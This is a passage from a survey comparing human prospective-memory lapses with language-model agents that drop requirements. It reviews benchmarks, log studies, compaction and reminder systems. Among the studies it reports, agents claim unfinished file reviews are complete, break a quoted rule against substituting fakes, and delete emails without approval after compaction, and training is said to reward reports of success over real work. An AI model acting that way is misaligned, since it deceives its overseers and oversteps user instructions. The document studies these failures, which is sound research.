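An agent also has to decide when to act, and a conversation with one right moment for a reminder tests only part of this. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, July 2026) adapts Virtual Week, a board game psychologists use to study prospective memory, into a text simulation. The simulated week has 80 steps, such as making breakfast, and at each one the agent chooses how to carry on with the day and whether to do any postponed tasks. Some tasks fall due at a certain time, like taking asthma medicine at 21:00, and others after an event, like booking an appointment when a slot opens. Of the 83 tasks, seven span several days, and the user cancels or changes some. The menu of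 actions also contains decoys. The agent sees the contents of 11 information sources, including a clock and email, only when it checks them.

Counting completed tasks alone would reward an agent that selected everything on the menu, so Liu and Gabriel used the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A hit is a task done when due, a false alarm is an action taken when it was not due, and a miss is a due task left undone. If ten tasks are due, an agent that does six of them and has two false alarms scores 12 / (12 + 2 + 4), or 67 per cent. An agent that does all ten but has ten false alarms also scores 67 per cent, as 20 / (20 + 10 + 0). The score counts both kinds of error equally, so it does not show which kind an agent tends to make.

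Liu and Gabriel's tables show that eight models averaged 65.1 per cent in the best of eight set-ups, in which the agent could switch on regular prompts to check its sources. Their abstract reports this figure as the best result and attributes it to a GPT-5.4 agent, but GPT-5.4 scored 79.1 per cent in that set-up, the highest score in the study. Without any help, the models averaged 60.0 per cent, and GPT-5.3-Codex did best with 78.9 per cent.

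The agents did worst on tasks that depended on checking something. In the best set-up, they completed 54.7 per cent of tasks that required checking the clock but only 10.0 per cent of those that required checking another hidden source. They made 130 checks across the eight models, about 16 per model for the whole week. For many of these tasks, the agent probably remembered what to do but never found out that it was time to do it. Frequent checking was not enough either, as a version in which a coordinating agent took advice from three others made 1,661 checks and completed 5.0 per cent of the hidden-source tasks.

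Tasks that lasted more than one day were also difficult, and the best set-up completed 50.0 per cent of them. No set-up did better than 47.2 per cent on tasks that the user had changed. Rescheduling adds a way to fail, because an agent can correctly carry out the old version of the task.

All these results come from one invented week, with one run for each model and set-up. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 42.0 to 71.9 per cent when it could switch on the prompts, while the much larger Qwen3-32B fell from 51.4 to 48.5. This suggests that luck affected individual scores a good deal, and only repeated runs could show how much.

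### Interruptions and changed requests

The most realistic test of interruption uses voice agents that can listen while they speak, so a user can cut in at any time. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested five commercial agents of this kind: GPT Live 1.0, GPT Realtime 1.5, GPT Realtime 2, Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live. A simulated user held 140 conversations with each agent, asking it to do everyday tasks such as looking up travel information.

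In one group of tests, the user made five requests, then withdrew one, added one or asked for a particular result first. One of the five requests took a minute to complete, so the agent had to keep track of it while reporting the other results. A conversation counted as complete only if the agent obtained and announced every result the user still wanted. The highest completion rate after these changes was 55 per cent.

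In the other group, the agent was reading out a five-item report when the user asked it to pause or asked a follow-up question. He and colleagues counted the items the user heard in full, either before the interruption or after the agent resumed. Four of the five agents omitted at least 23 per cent of the information on average, which is more than one item per report. A person who stops mid-report knows roughly how far they got, but a voice agent may have generated speech that the user never hears, because most of the systems tested discarded unplayed audio after an interruption. If the agent then continues from the end of what it generated, the user misses the discarded items.

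Every report in this second group was interrupted, so there is no omission rate for uninterrupted reports to compare against, and the 23 per cent cannot all be attributed to the interruption. The doughnut-machine experiments did include uninterrupted orders, so the comparison with them is only approximate. Differences between the agents may also come from the services that run them. Grok's service, for example, required the results of all outstanding jobs before the agent could continue speaking, which delayed its first report regardless of the model's behaviour.

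Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, studied interruptions that change the task. They took 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map, and split each into an opening request and a later message. The message added a requirement, corrected a mistake in the request or removed a detail. It arrived 60 per cent of the way through the actions the agent had taken in an earlier run on the opening request alone. The agent then had up to 30 more actions to satisfy the revised request.

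After a message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 91 of the 165 tasks (55 per cent), Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 73, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 63, DeepSeek-V3.1 on 49, a Qwen3 model on 44 and Mistral Large 3 on 36. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message, and extra actions after that helped little. The agents had to combine the new message with the job they were already doing, whereas the arithmetic that interrupted people in the human experiments was unrelated to their job.

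Zou and colleagues compare these results with runs in which the agent never received the later message. Those runs almost always failed when the missing message corrected a mistake. When it added a requirement, Opus still satisfied the final request on 22 tasks. The researchers had meant every message to be essential, so either some were not or the automatic checks passed a few wrong answers.

These runs provide a minimum but do not show how much an interruption affects performance. Measuring that would require giving agents the whole request at the start, which the researchers could have done because they made each task by splitting a complete request. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how many of Opus's 74 failures after an added requirement came from the late message and how many from the difficulty of the websites.

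## Dropped requirements in records of agent runs

Controlled tests measure how often a model misses a requirement that a researcher planted. To learn what agents drop in longer, messier work, researchers read logs of their runs, much as accident investigators use cockpit recordings. An agent's log is usually more complete than a cockpit recording because it lists every command and result in order, often with the reasoning the model wrote before each one. But that reasoning is also model output, and it may not show why the agent left something out.

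### From logs to causes

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs: 1,851 on command-line tasks, 565 on software repairs and 102 on analyses of biological data. The command-line and software-repair runs used the 2025 models Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2.

People first marked the earliest mistake in each run. To count, a decision had to change something, be wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and lead away from any path that could still solve the task. Two annotators worked independently, and their agreement on which step was the first mistake was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 3.1 Pro then read each log and assigned every marked mistake to one of 88 categories, which the codebook groups into ten families. A second Gemini model repeated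 the sorting. The two models agreed fairly well on the family (0.66) but poorly on the exact category (0.30), so Rahman and colleagues draw no conclusions from single categories. Google makes both models, so even their agreement may partly reflect shared tendencies.

A codebook also limits what its users can find. Rahman and colleagues wrote their codebook before the sorting began, using the research literature and a first reading of failed runs, and the judges never used ten of its categories. One of the ten is "retrieval failure", in which the model has the information in its context but does not use it when needed. This category is probably the closest to a lapse of prospective memory, and TriggerBench found many such cases by asking models directly for facts they had not acted on. Someone reading a log sees only that the agent did not meet a requirement, and may well choose "ignored a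 constraint" instead.

Like pilots' incident reports, studies of only failed runs cannot show whether the habit blamed for a failure is just as common when things go well. Rahman and colleagues partly avoid this problem by including successful runs. By their counts, agents solved the task in 1,151 runs, 343 of which (30 per cent) contained a marked mistake.

### After the first mistake

In the runs with a marked first mistake, the agent failed to solve the task 69.5 per cent of the time. In 38.5 per cent of these runs, its reasoning never acknowledged the mistake, and in 72.6 per cent it continued without correcting the mistake. The last category includes declaring the task done along with other behaviours, so it does not show how often agents falsely reported success.

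Rahman and colleagues call this combination the failure signature, but its three parts occurred together in only 13.7 per cent of runs. If they were independent, we would expect about 19 per cent (0.695 × 0.385 × 0.726). The kind of task seems to explain the gap. In software repairs, agents overlooked the mistake in their reasoning 76 per cent of the time, yet they solved 72 per cent of the tasks, because a failing test often exposed the error anyway. On the command line, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19 per cent of the tasks. Noticing made little difference there, since agents recovered in 18 per cent of runs when they noticed and 16 per cent when they did not. Rahman and colleagues call the recovery and noticing results "directional" because they rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study.

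About 84 per cent of the failed software and command-line runs ended on a step that annotators had labelled correct. This is partly true by definition, because annotators found no single decisive mistake in 43 per cent of all failed runs, and a run with no wrong step must end on a correct one. Without those runs the share is still roughly 70 per cent, so the last step of a failed run usually looks correct.

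This method handles omissions badly, because annotators label the steps an agent took, and skipped steps don't appear in the log. Suppose the agent building the password reset does seven things correctly but never removes the setting that diverts email. The only step an annotator could mark as a mistake is the closing message, and one annotator might mark it while another finds no mistake. Rahman and colleagues interpret the 588 failed runs without a first mistake as failures that build up gradually, but some of those runs could have failed because the agent dropped a requirement.

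The codebook also spreads omissions across families. "Skipped a step" and "ignored a constraint" belong to planning, "premature 'done'" to termination, "forgot a sub-goal" to memory and "incomplete answer" to output. The judges agreed poorly on single categories, so adding these up would not produce a reliable total. Planning as a whole accounts for 24.0 per cent of the 6,967 mistakes, termination for 2.7 per cent and memory for 1.2 per cent. The planning figure includes many errors that are not omissions, such as choosing an approach that could never work.

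### Requirements lost among files, menus and devices

In *Omni-Workspace*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents folders of recordings, videos, images and documents, and asked for finished files such as a research report. Preview versions of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted the same 380 tasks once. Another model, Qwen3.7-Max, sorted the errors in the 760 logs into six categories and found 272 requirement omissions, such as analysing one recording when the task asked for a comparison of two.

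Wang and colleagues group three errors as "task-state drift", which means losing track of requirements, evidence or progress. Requirement omission was the most common of the three, with 272 cases, but the agents misread or misheard their material more often, 414 times. The omissions affected at most 36 per cent of the runs, and fewer if some runs had several. The omission category also includes replacing a requirement with something else, which may be a deliberate choice. Some requirements may also be unfinished rather than dropped, because the software stopped every run after 50 steps.

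The count depends on error labels from a single model, Qwen3.7-Max. When Rahman and colleagues asked six other strong models to find the first mistake in a run, the best found it in 26.8 per cent of the failed software runs and 32.3 per cent of the failed command-line runs. Qwen3.7-Max's task was probably easier, because it could compare the request with the finished files and a reference answer. But Wang and colleagues did not check whether different judges agreed on the error labels, only whether they agreed on the scores for finished files.

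Human annotators did the sorting in *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate desktop programs. Eight blind people used such an agent on their own computers for three weeks and gave it 1,258 commands in 12 applications. The agent ran on GPT-5 during the study, and the researchers later repeated the commands with four other models. GPT-5 fully completed 52.5 per cent of the commands and partly completed another 34.3 per cent.

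GPT-5 partly completed 431 commands, and in 89 of them it started correctly but dropped something the user had specified. When asked to change the font to Arial and the size to 14, agents sometimes changed only the font. In a similar case in the paper's appendix, a user wanted a footer with the page number centred, and the agent inserted the number but aligned it to the right. The 89 cases are about 7 per cent of all commands. Because the study recorded successes too, this is close to a base rate for dropped requirements. The rate is probably higher for commands with several requirements, since many of the commands had only one.

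Agents also missed final actions. One agent, told to save a Word file as a PDF, found the export option and selected PDF but never clicked Save. The user's main goal was a PDF, and none exists until the agent clicks Save, so this is not a post-completion error, though it resembles leaving an original in the photocopier. Kodandaram and colleagues do not say how often this happened. They report that 76 of GPT-5's partly completed commands involved a failure to recognize when to stop, but that count includes both stopping too early and not stopping at all. In one of these runs, an agent made the new Excel sheet the user wanted and then kept adding more.

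The chance of missing a part grows when the parts of a task are in different places. *DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks that involve phones, Linux computers and a simulated smart home. One task might require a note on a particular phone, a data file on the computer and a scheduled action for a household device, and it counts as complete only if all three are right. The best of five agent systems completed 12.5 per cent of the tasks. About 28.7 per cent of the failed runs had met at least one of the conditions. This is not a rate of omission, because some of those agents stopped before everything was done but others mixed up the devices or produced a wrong result. Omissions are still easy to overlook in this design, because the agent sees the state of the smart home only when it asks and cannot infer from success on one device that the others are done.

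### A shelter without a lock

A skipped last step is easy to follow in a survival game. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released 14 agents into the same game world for seven hours. Each agent used a different model in the same harness, Claude Code. The researchers told each agent to read the game's public guide and play its character, and at fixed intervals sent it the same short prompt to continue. The agents could find food, make tools, explore dungeons and build a shelter.

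A shelter has 37 pieces in four stages: foundation, walls and doors, roof, and furniture. The instructions for building it are on the same page of the guide as those for fitting a lock to the door, which takes two units of wood and one of stone. Building the shelter takes hundreds of trips to gather and carry materials, and a counter shows how many pieces are in place.

GPT-6 Astra built all 37 pieces of its shelter. When the counter reached 37/37, it turned to other activities and never fitted the lock. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did the same, while the other three agents that finished a shelter did fit a lock.

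| Model | Actions in the game | Lock fitted | Building score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 14,607 | Yes | 100 | 47.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18,439 | No | 72.7 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,935 | Yes | 100 | 44.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 10,532 | Yes | 100 | 44.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,637 | No | 72.7 | 38.9 |

The lock is worth 3 of the 11 points for building, and building makes up 15 per cent of the overall score. Fitting the lock would have added about 4.1 points to the overall score (0.15 × 27.3). Claude Sonnet 5.5 would then have scored 50.1 and moved from third place to first, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, which led with 48.7 and built nothing.

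Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter helped agents stay on task during the long job, and that the agents overlooked the lock because it had no counter of its own. On this reading, the agents took 37/37 to mean the job was done, much as people at a photocopier do when the last copy drops into the tray. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two omissions, with one run per model and no version of the game in which the lock had a counter. Total activity does not distinguish the agents that left out the lock from the others, since they were the most active and the second least active of the five.

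Alternatively, compaction during the seven hours may have removed the instructions for the lock, or an agent may have considered the lock and decided that something else was a better use of its time. The guide described the lock, but nobody had told the agents to fit one, so strictly speaking these two left out an optional step rather than a requirement.

Agents in the same game did much better when something went visibly wrong. Every agent that ran out of food eventually found some and recovered. The game rejected 468 attempts by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro to place a building before the agent found valid ground. This persistence depends on an error message, and an unlocked door does not produce one. Failing tests helped the agents repairing software in the same way, but a test catches a missing requirement only if someone wrote it to check that requirement.

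### How many omissions come last?

To find out whether agents are especially likely to skip final steps, a researcher would need to know what share of the runs that reached the main goal with a step still due left that step out. The researcher would also need the omission rate for an equally easy step earlier in the task. The doughnut-machine experiments allowed this kind of comparison because they recorded errors at earlier steps as well as at the final cleaning.

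None of these five studies of agents reports such a rate. The game comes closest, with two omissions in five completed shelters (40 per cent), but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 77 per cent. This rate also can't be compared with one for an earlier step, because an agent that missed one of the 37 pieces would have seen an incomplete counter, and Lin and colleagues would not have counted its shelter as finished.

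The timing of mistakes in a log doesn't settle the question either. Rahman and colleagues found that termination errors, such as declaring a task done too soon, made up about 6 per cent of the mistakes in the last third of failed runs and were rare before that. But a late mistake in the log can come from an earlier omission, because an agent that forgets a requirement due halfway through still declares the task done at the end.

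The desktop study could probably provide an answer. Its annotators worked out the minimum steps for each command and how many of them each agent completed before it went wrong. On the commands it partly completed, GPT-5 finished an average of 68.3 per cent of the steps. On three-step commands, an agent that always missed only the last step would score 67 per cent, but so would one that always missed only the middle step, if the annotators gave credit for the step after it. Kodandaram and colleagues have released the step-by-step records, so someone could count the missing steps by position.

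## Whether the human explanations fit language models

Each theory of human forgetting predicts when people will omit steps, and researchers can look for the same pattern in language models. A match does not show that the causes are the same. A model that misses more requirements in long tasks might be forgetting them in some sense, but it might also no longer have the text in its context, have misread the request or have stopped early.

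### Delay

Altmann and Trafton's model predicts that a goal fades with time unless the person keeps thinking of it. Language models also miss more after a gap. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, they gave fewer unprompted reminders in longer conversations, though they could still answer direct questions about the same facts. But only more text or more work can make a difference to a language model, not time alone. If an agent pauses overnight, it receives the same text in the morning, and every instruction has the same influence as the evening before.

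More text could matter because of attention, the calculation a model uses to weigh earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The weights in each calculation add up to one, so any weight on new text reduces the share left for the old. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) shows that if a model attends to everything equally, the prompt's share of attention is inversely proportional to the length of the text. A prompt of 500 tokens would get 10 per cent of the attention in a context of 5,000 tokens and 1 per cent in one of 50,000. The quantity inside the logarithm in Altmann and Trafton's formula (n/√T) falls more slowly, to about a third when the delay is ten times as long. Real models do not attend equally to everything, and the high scores on direct questions show that an old fact can still get attention when the latest message points to it.

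*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that has a standing instruction to run the tests after every edit but stops running them in a long session, although the instruction is still in its context window. The paper says the same drift leads agents to declare tasks complete too soon. Gamage's results partly support this account. Models broke more rules as the number of tokens grew, but the number of turns made no detectable difference.

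*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reached a different conclusion by comparing agents on tasks of increasing length with their normal context, a compressed one, or one padded with extra text. With the normal context, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36 per cent. The cut was nearly the same with padding, at 33 per cent, but rose to 50 per cent with compression. If context length caused the decline, padding should have made it steeper and compression should have reduced it.

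The two results may not conflict, because Gamage counted broken rules in a single reply, while the other experiment measured success on tasks in which each step depends on the ones before. An early error carries forward in such tasks, so success falls with the number of steps even if the agent forgets nothing. Neither result looks much like a goal fading with time.

### Competing work

Mittal suggests that a hard problem comes to dominate a model's internal state, so a format rule has less influence on the next token. This resembles Byrne and Bovair's account, in which a busy mind has too little activation. Altmann and Trafton had criticized the assumption that total activation stays constant. That assumption is true of attention weights, but a model makes many attention calculations in parallel for every token, and some can attend to the rule while others process the arithmetic. Mittal tested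 only behaviour, so it remains unknown whether the representations compete.

Many of the failures Mittal reports have a simpler explanation, since the models may have read the rule as covering only part of the reply. The reminders that Zhang and colleagues tested are less ambiguous, and models gave fewer of them when the user's last message also asked for something else. Longer reasoning shrank this effect. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 gave 64.6 per cent of the reminders that competed with another request, and at its highest setting it gave 91.6 per cent. Without a competing request, the figures were 89.8 and 98.2 per cent. It correctly stayed silent about as often at both settings (42.9 and 43.9 per cent), so the extra reasoning did not simply make it issue reminders more freely.

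If the cause were a fixed shortage of memory, writing more text should not help. These figures suggest that the model needs a chance to attend to the reminder before it answers, and that reasoning about the user's message provides one. Reasoning about something else would not, which may be why a Qwen3 model gave fewer reminders after long solutions to mathematics problems.

People also do worse on an ongoing task while holding an intention in mind. Mittal found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 6 to 10 percentage points in all three models when they also had to follow a format rule. Some of this drop may come from the scoring program, which searched for a phrase such as "The answer is (B)" and, failing that, for the first capital letter from A to D. Two of the 15 rules required a reply entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case, either of which could make the program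 misread the answer.

### The last step

Byrne and Bovair predict that people are especially likely to miss a step that comes after the main goal. The evidence for this in models is limited. Some models did badly on required endings, and two of five agents that built a shelter in a game never fitted its lock.

A tendency to stop early could also explain why agents miss later requirements more often. Suppose that an agent working through the eight password-reset requirements has a 2 per cent chance of stopping for good after each one. It would miss the third requirement 4 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98^2) and the eighth 13 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98^7), even if the eighth were no easier to forget. Early stopping predicts that omissions rise steadily along the list, whereas Byrne and Bovair's account predicts a jump once the feature works. None of the records of agent runs shows which explanation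 is right.

An agent has a reason to stop at that point that people don't. Its loop ends whenever the model produces a message without a tool call, and in the model's training examples, passing tests probably often came just before such a message. This would also produce a jump, so a jump alone would not show that agents and people share a mechanism.

### Resuming after a break, and what compaction deletes

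People who return to an interrupted task often lose their place, but an agent can usually find its place in the transcript. When voice agents skipped items after a user interrupted, part of the cause may have been software that discarded speech the user had not yet heard.

Compaction is a closer match to an interruption, because the agent has to carry on from a summary. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters on long jobs such as replicating research papers and rebuilding programs from scratch. They varied how full the context could get before compaction. The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest setting and no more than about twice at the highest. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same either way. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38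 on replicating papers.

Models could mostly resume because their work was in files they could read again. Rules that existed only in the prompt did not survive as well. The program-building task had three rules: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three was missing from the first summary and about two after the tenth compaction, so the loss slowed after the first summary. If each summary had dropped each remaining rule with a probability of one in three, an average of only about 0.05 rules would have survived ten compactions (3 × (2/3)^10). A rule that gets into the first summary apparently tends to pass into later ones.

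After an interruption, the students in the UNRAVEL experiment lost their place but still applied the rule for each step correctly. These agents did nearly the opposite, keeping their place but losing track of the rules.

In real coding sessions from SWE-chat, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Omitting an instruction from a summary does not necessarily lead the agent to violate it, but *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a case where it did. A user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and not to act until instructed. The agent obeyed until compaction, then deleted ten emails without approval.

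*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this deletion from the weakening influence of an instruction that is still present. When the text remains, a question or a cue can restore its influence, as it can remind someone who has just left an original in the photocopier. After deletion, a cue can help only if the instruction also exists somewhere else. Compaction cannot explain Gamage's results, because those conversations peaked at about 35,000 tokens, well within the models' context windows.

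Information can also disappear before a model reads it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes how the harness can lose a tool's result by shortening it to fit a limit, dropping it with older messages, or failing to pass one worker's findings to the worker writing the final answer. Theories of human memory have little to add here, since they explain how people forget information they have received.

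### Habit against an unusual instruction

Norman drove home without his fish because he followed his usual route out of habit. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, looked for a similar effect in agents. The revised version of their June 2026 study covers five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. They took 400 moments from the middle of tasks in simulated households, science laboratories and an online shop, and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The models could still see what had happened so far, and could ask a question instead of acting.

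GPT-5.6 Sol acted anyway in 81.3 per cent of its responses in the households, 36.7 per cent in the laboratories and 94.6 per cent in the shop. In the households, it acted 99.7 per cent of the time when earlier steps suggested a definite next one, as when it had picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe. When it still had to choose an object or a destination, it acted 28.9 per cent of the time. This looks like the chain of cues that Altmann and Trafton describe, in which each step prompts the next.

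Carrying on may be reasonable, because the history gives clues to the goal, and a person handed a half-finished job might finish it too. But some responses are harder to defend. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 actions in the shop, and in 920 of them it explicitly noted that the requirements were missing. Qwen3.5-Plus bought a grey curtain, reasoning that the user must want grey because the model itself had just selected grey. These responses differ from Norman's lapse, since he did not notice that he was driving past the fish store.

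While training seven smaller models on demonstrations, Liu and colleagues also replaced the task with a different one that made the recorded next action wrong. As training went on, the models' attention to the task description generally fell, and in most settings they repeated the old action more often. Qwen3-8B, trained on demonstrations that began by restating the task, correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. This is much like a pilot accepting a heading of 330 degrees and then turning to the usual 300.

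The habit seems to have a different origin in language models, though. A pilot acquires it by flying the same departure many times, whereas a model is trained to predict the next action in someone else's demonstration. The model can do this equally well by checking the task or by continuing the usual sequence, so training doesn't force it to check the task. When Liu and colleagues added a penalty that kept predictions dependent on the task, Qwen3-8B's success on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 42.5 to 47.6 per cent. Most of this work used small models and training on demonstrations, so it may not explain the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol.

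### A lapse or an unchecked claim

Training may also teach a model to report success. Developers often train agents with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that when an incorrect solution passes the tests, training reinforces it. Automated tests for the password reset might well not check whether the agent removed the setting that diverts email. A run that left the setting in place would then get the same score as one that removed it.

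Yang and colleagues add that a grader who credits an agent's report without examining the records rewards the report rather than the work. In one case they mention, a model trained to simulate the results of an agent's tool calls learned to insert assurances of success, which raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate. Ontario's hospitals had a comparable incentive because they counted their own use of the surgical checklist.

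An agent can leave out a required step, which may be a lapse, and then make a second error by reporting the step as done without checking. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors separately. In 1,140 runs, 12 models had to review a set of files small enough to fit in the context window and report how they had scoped the review. In 67.9 per cent of runs, the agent did not look at every file, even though a single distinctive line from a file was enough to count as looking at it. Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8 per cent claimed to be complete, 27.5 per cent did not mention the gap, and the remaining fifth admitted it.

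If agents had simply overlooked files and then written their reports from the transcript, far more of them would have mentioned the gap. They still had the transcript, whereas in Reason's shower example the water had washed away the evidence. The form of the error also varied between models. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed completeness in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews and was silent about the gap in none. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed completeness in 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews and was silent in 54. Each model ran in its own company's harness, so the difference could come from the harness as well as from training.

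The evidence that training causes false reports is indirect. A person who believes a job is finished will say so without any reward, and an agent might do the equivalent. But forgetting cannot account for every case. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), some agents quoted the rule against substituting fakes for missing software components and then broke it, though the samples were small.

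### Where the comparison fails

Reason's account of skilled routine fits a pilot who has set the flaps thousands of times, but an agent may see the instruction to remove a particular email setting in only one prompt. The account fits steps such as running tests better than requirements specific to one task, because those steps occur often in training. People also omit fewer steps with practice, but an agent learns nothing from one run to the next unless the harness keeps notes or the developer retrains the model.

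Unlike people, models do not tire, although their decline in long tasks can look like fatigue. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found that success fell at about the same rate when the agent received all the operations in a single prompt instead of over a long session. Rushing to finish as the context window fills may also look like fatigue, but not every model version does this.

Two copies of a model have identical weights, so given the same text they tend to make the same mistakes. Two pilots differ in training and experience, though both may expect to see the same switch in the same position. In Liu and Gabriel's simulated week, a coordinating agent with three helpers running on the same model did worse on tasks that depended on hidden information than the single agent with the best overall score. The shared model could explain this result, but so could the design of the team.

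Dividing work among copies can still help. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of the review, the agents covered more of the files, but a large majority of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. A copy that starts with a fresh context at least has not already reported that the work is done.

### Working theory or analogy

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases a software design on the psychology of prospective memory. Psychologists divide remembering an intention into four phases: forming it, retaining it, starting to act on it, and carrying it out. The system built on this division, PRO-MEMORY, keeps a list of pending intentions and the messages they came from. It compares each new event with the list and decides whether to act, look something up or wait. After acting on a one-off intention, it removes that intention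 from the list, partly because people sometimes carry out the same intention twice.

In Liu and Gabriel's simulated week, GPT-4o's score rose from 47.8 per cent without a memory system to 70.1 with PRO-MEMORY. But a rival system, which uses a second agent to supply reminders and does not model the four phases, reached 69.1. Bei and colleagues also switched off parts of PRO-MEMORY one at a time. Discarding pending intentions at each new event lowered the scores of two Claude models by only about two points, possibly because the original messages were still in the context window. Cutting the links between intentions and their supporting messages lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by more than eight points and more than doubled its false alarms. So retaining the intention, which theories of human forgetting treat as the main difficulty, mattered less here than judging whether it was time to act.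 Liu and Gabriel similarly concluded that the problem is not simply forgetting. Agents are hard to calibrate, because those that catch more due tasks often also act when nothing is due.

Mittal is more cautious and calls the pattern only a "functional analog" of prospective memory, meaning the behaviour is similar whatever causes it. Mittal still claims to replicate three classic human findings: people forget more under load, do better with prominent cues, and are more likely to miss an action due later. The last claim is the weakest, because many of the endings counted as missed were in the reply but came too early.

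The caution about causes is right, but a designer does not have to settle the causes before borrowing a remedy. A list of pending intentions can help an agent even if nothing inside the model resembles human memory. Borrowing is riskier when the remedy depends on the human cause. A few seconds' warning before an interruption helps a person connect the unfinished goal with a cue, but a pause does not help an agent unless the agent uses it to write something down.

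## Tests of reminders, lists and checks for agents

Developers have already given agents counterparts of most of the remedies that help pilots, nurses and students.

| What helps people | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|
| A cue just before the step is due | A message that the harness adds while the model works, or as it tries to finish |
| A written list of steps | A list of requirements or pending tasks in the context window or a file |
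| A second person who checks | Another pass by the same model, a different model, or a program that tests the result |
| An interlock | A harness that does not end the run until a check passes |

Most tests of these remedies measure how many tasks an agent completes. Agents also fail for reasons other than dropped requirements, so a higher score does not show how many omissions a remedy prevented.

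### Reminders at the moment of need

In March 2026, Mittal tested a prompt that put the format rule first, under a heading that called it important, and ended with a sentence telling the model to follow all the formatting instructions above. When given five arithmetic problems to solve, o4-mini followed the rule in 92.6 per cent of replies, compared with 66.7 per cent without the reminder. The rate rose from 72.2 to 100 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 70.4 to 98.1 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B.

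These gains are suspiciously large. Every score with the reminder was higher than the same model's score on the original prompt with no arithmetic. If the reminder had only undone the forgetting caused by the extra work, scores should have returned to about that level. Mittal left the original writing task out of these prompts, which probably accounts for some of the gain. A test of the closing sentence would have to keep both tasks and add only that sentence.

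It is also unclear how much the reminder reduces accuracy. Llama solved 94.4 per cent of single arithmetic problems without a format rule and 83.3 per cent with a rule and a reminder, but some of the drop may come from the rule itself.

Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions at regular intervals during a long conversation and says in the abstract that this restores compliance, but none of the study's three conditions tested it. The recommended intervals are based on the turn at which compliance with the ban on bullet points falls to half, which Gamage puts at 10.6 for Mistral Large 3 and 7.1 for Qwen 3.5. By then the model is already breaking the rule half the time. Gamage says these figures come from the conversations with added cloud tools, but the Qwen figure matches only the conversations without them. With the tools, Qwen obeyed the ban in only 10 per cent of trials at turn 5, so a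 reminder every seven turns would come too late.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, ran a proper comparison in July at Meta. They paired the agent doing the task with a memory agent that keeps notes on requirements, facts about the system and failed attempts. Before each step, the memory agent reads the last eight messages, updates its notes and sends either a short reminder or nothing. The reminder appears only in the next call to the model. The design resembles the red arrow that Ratwani and Trafton showed students only when they were about to forget.

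Claude Opus 4.6 acted as the memory agent. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line jobs, and τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with and without the memory agent.

| Agent doing the task | Command-line jobs (85) | Customer service (278) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6 → 45.9 | 55.0 → 61.8 |
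| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5 → 45.9 | 66.2 → 68.7 |

With reminders, Sonnet completed seven more command-line jobs and Opus completed two more. Each agent tried each task only once, so Opus's two extra jobs could easily be luck. Sonnet's larger gain may come partly from a stronger model's advice. Opus's reminders also came from Opus, so its result is the fairer test of memory.

Wu and colleagues then tested altered versions of the system, using Sonnet on the customer-service tasks. The full system completed 61.2 per cent of tasks in this comparison, a version that had to send a reminder at every step completed 61.5, and one that sent reminders without keeping notes completed 60.8. Showing the agent all the notes at every step gave 58.6 per cent, the lowest of the four versions but above the 55.0 without help. According to the abstract, selective reminders outperform constant ones, but this is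 true only if the three kinds of customer service count equally despite their different numbers of tasks. With 278 tasks, chance can easily move a score by three points, so these results cannot show which version is best.

Some reminders were clearly about requirements. In one conversation, a customer claimed Gold status with an airline, but the records showed otherwise. Without the memory agent, Sonnet paid compensation based on the claim, while with it, Sonnet received a reminder to rely on the records. Other reminders were about failed commands or the cause of a bug, and Wu and colleagues did not report how much of the gain came from each kind.

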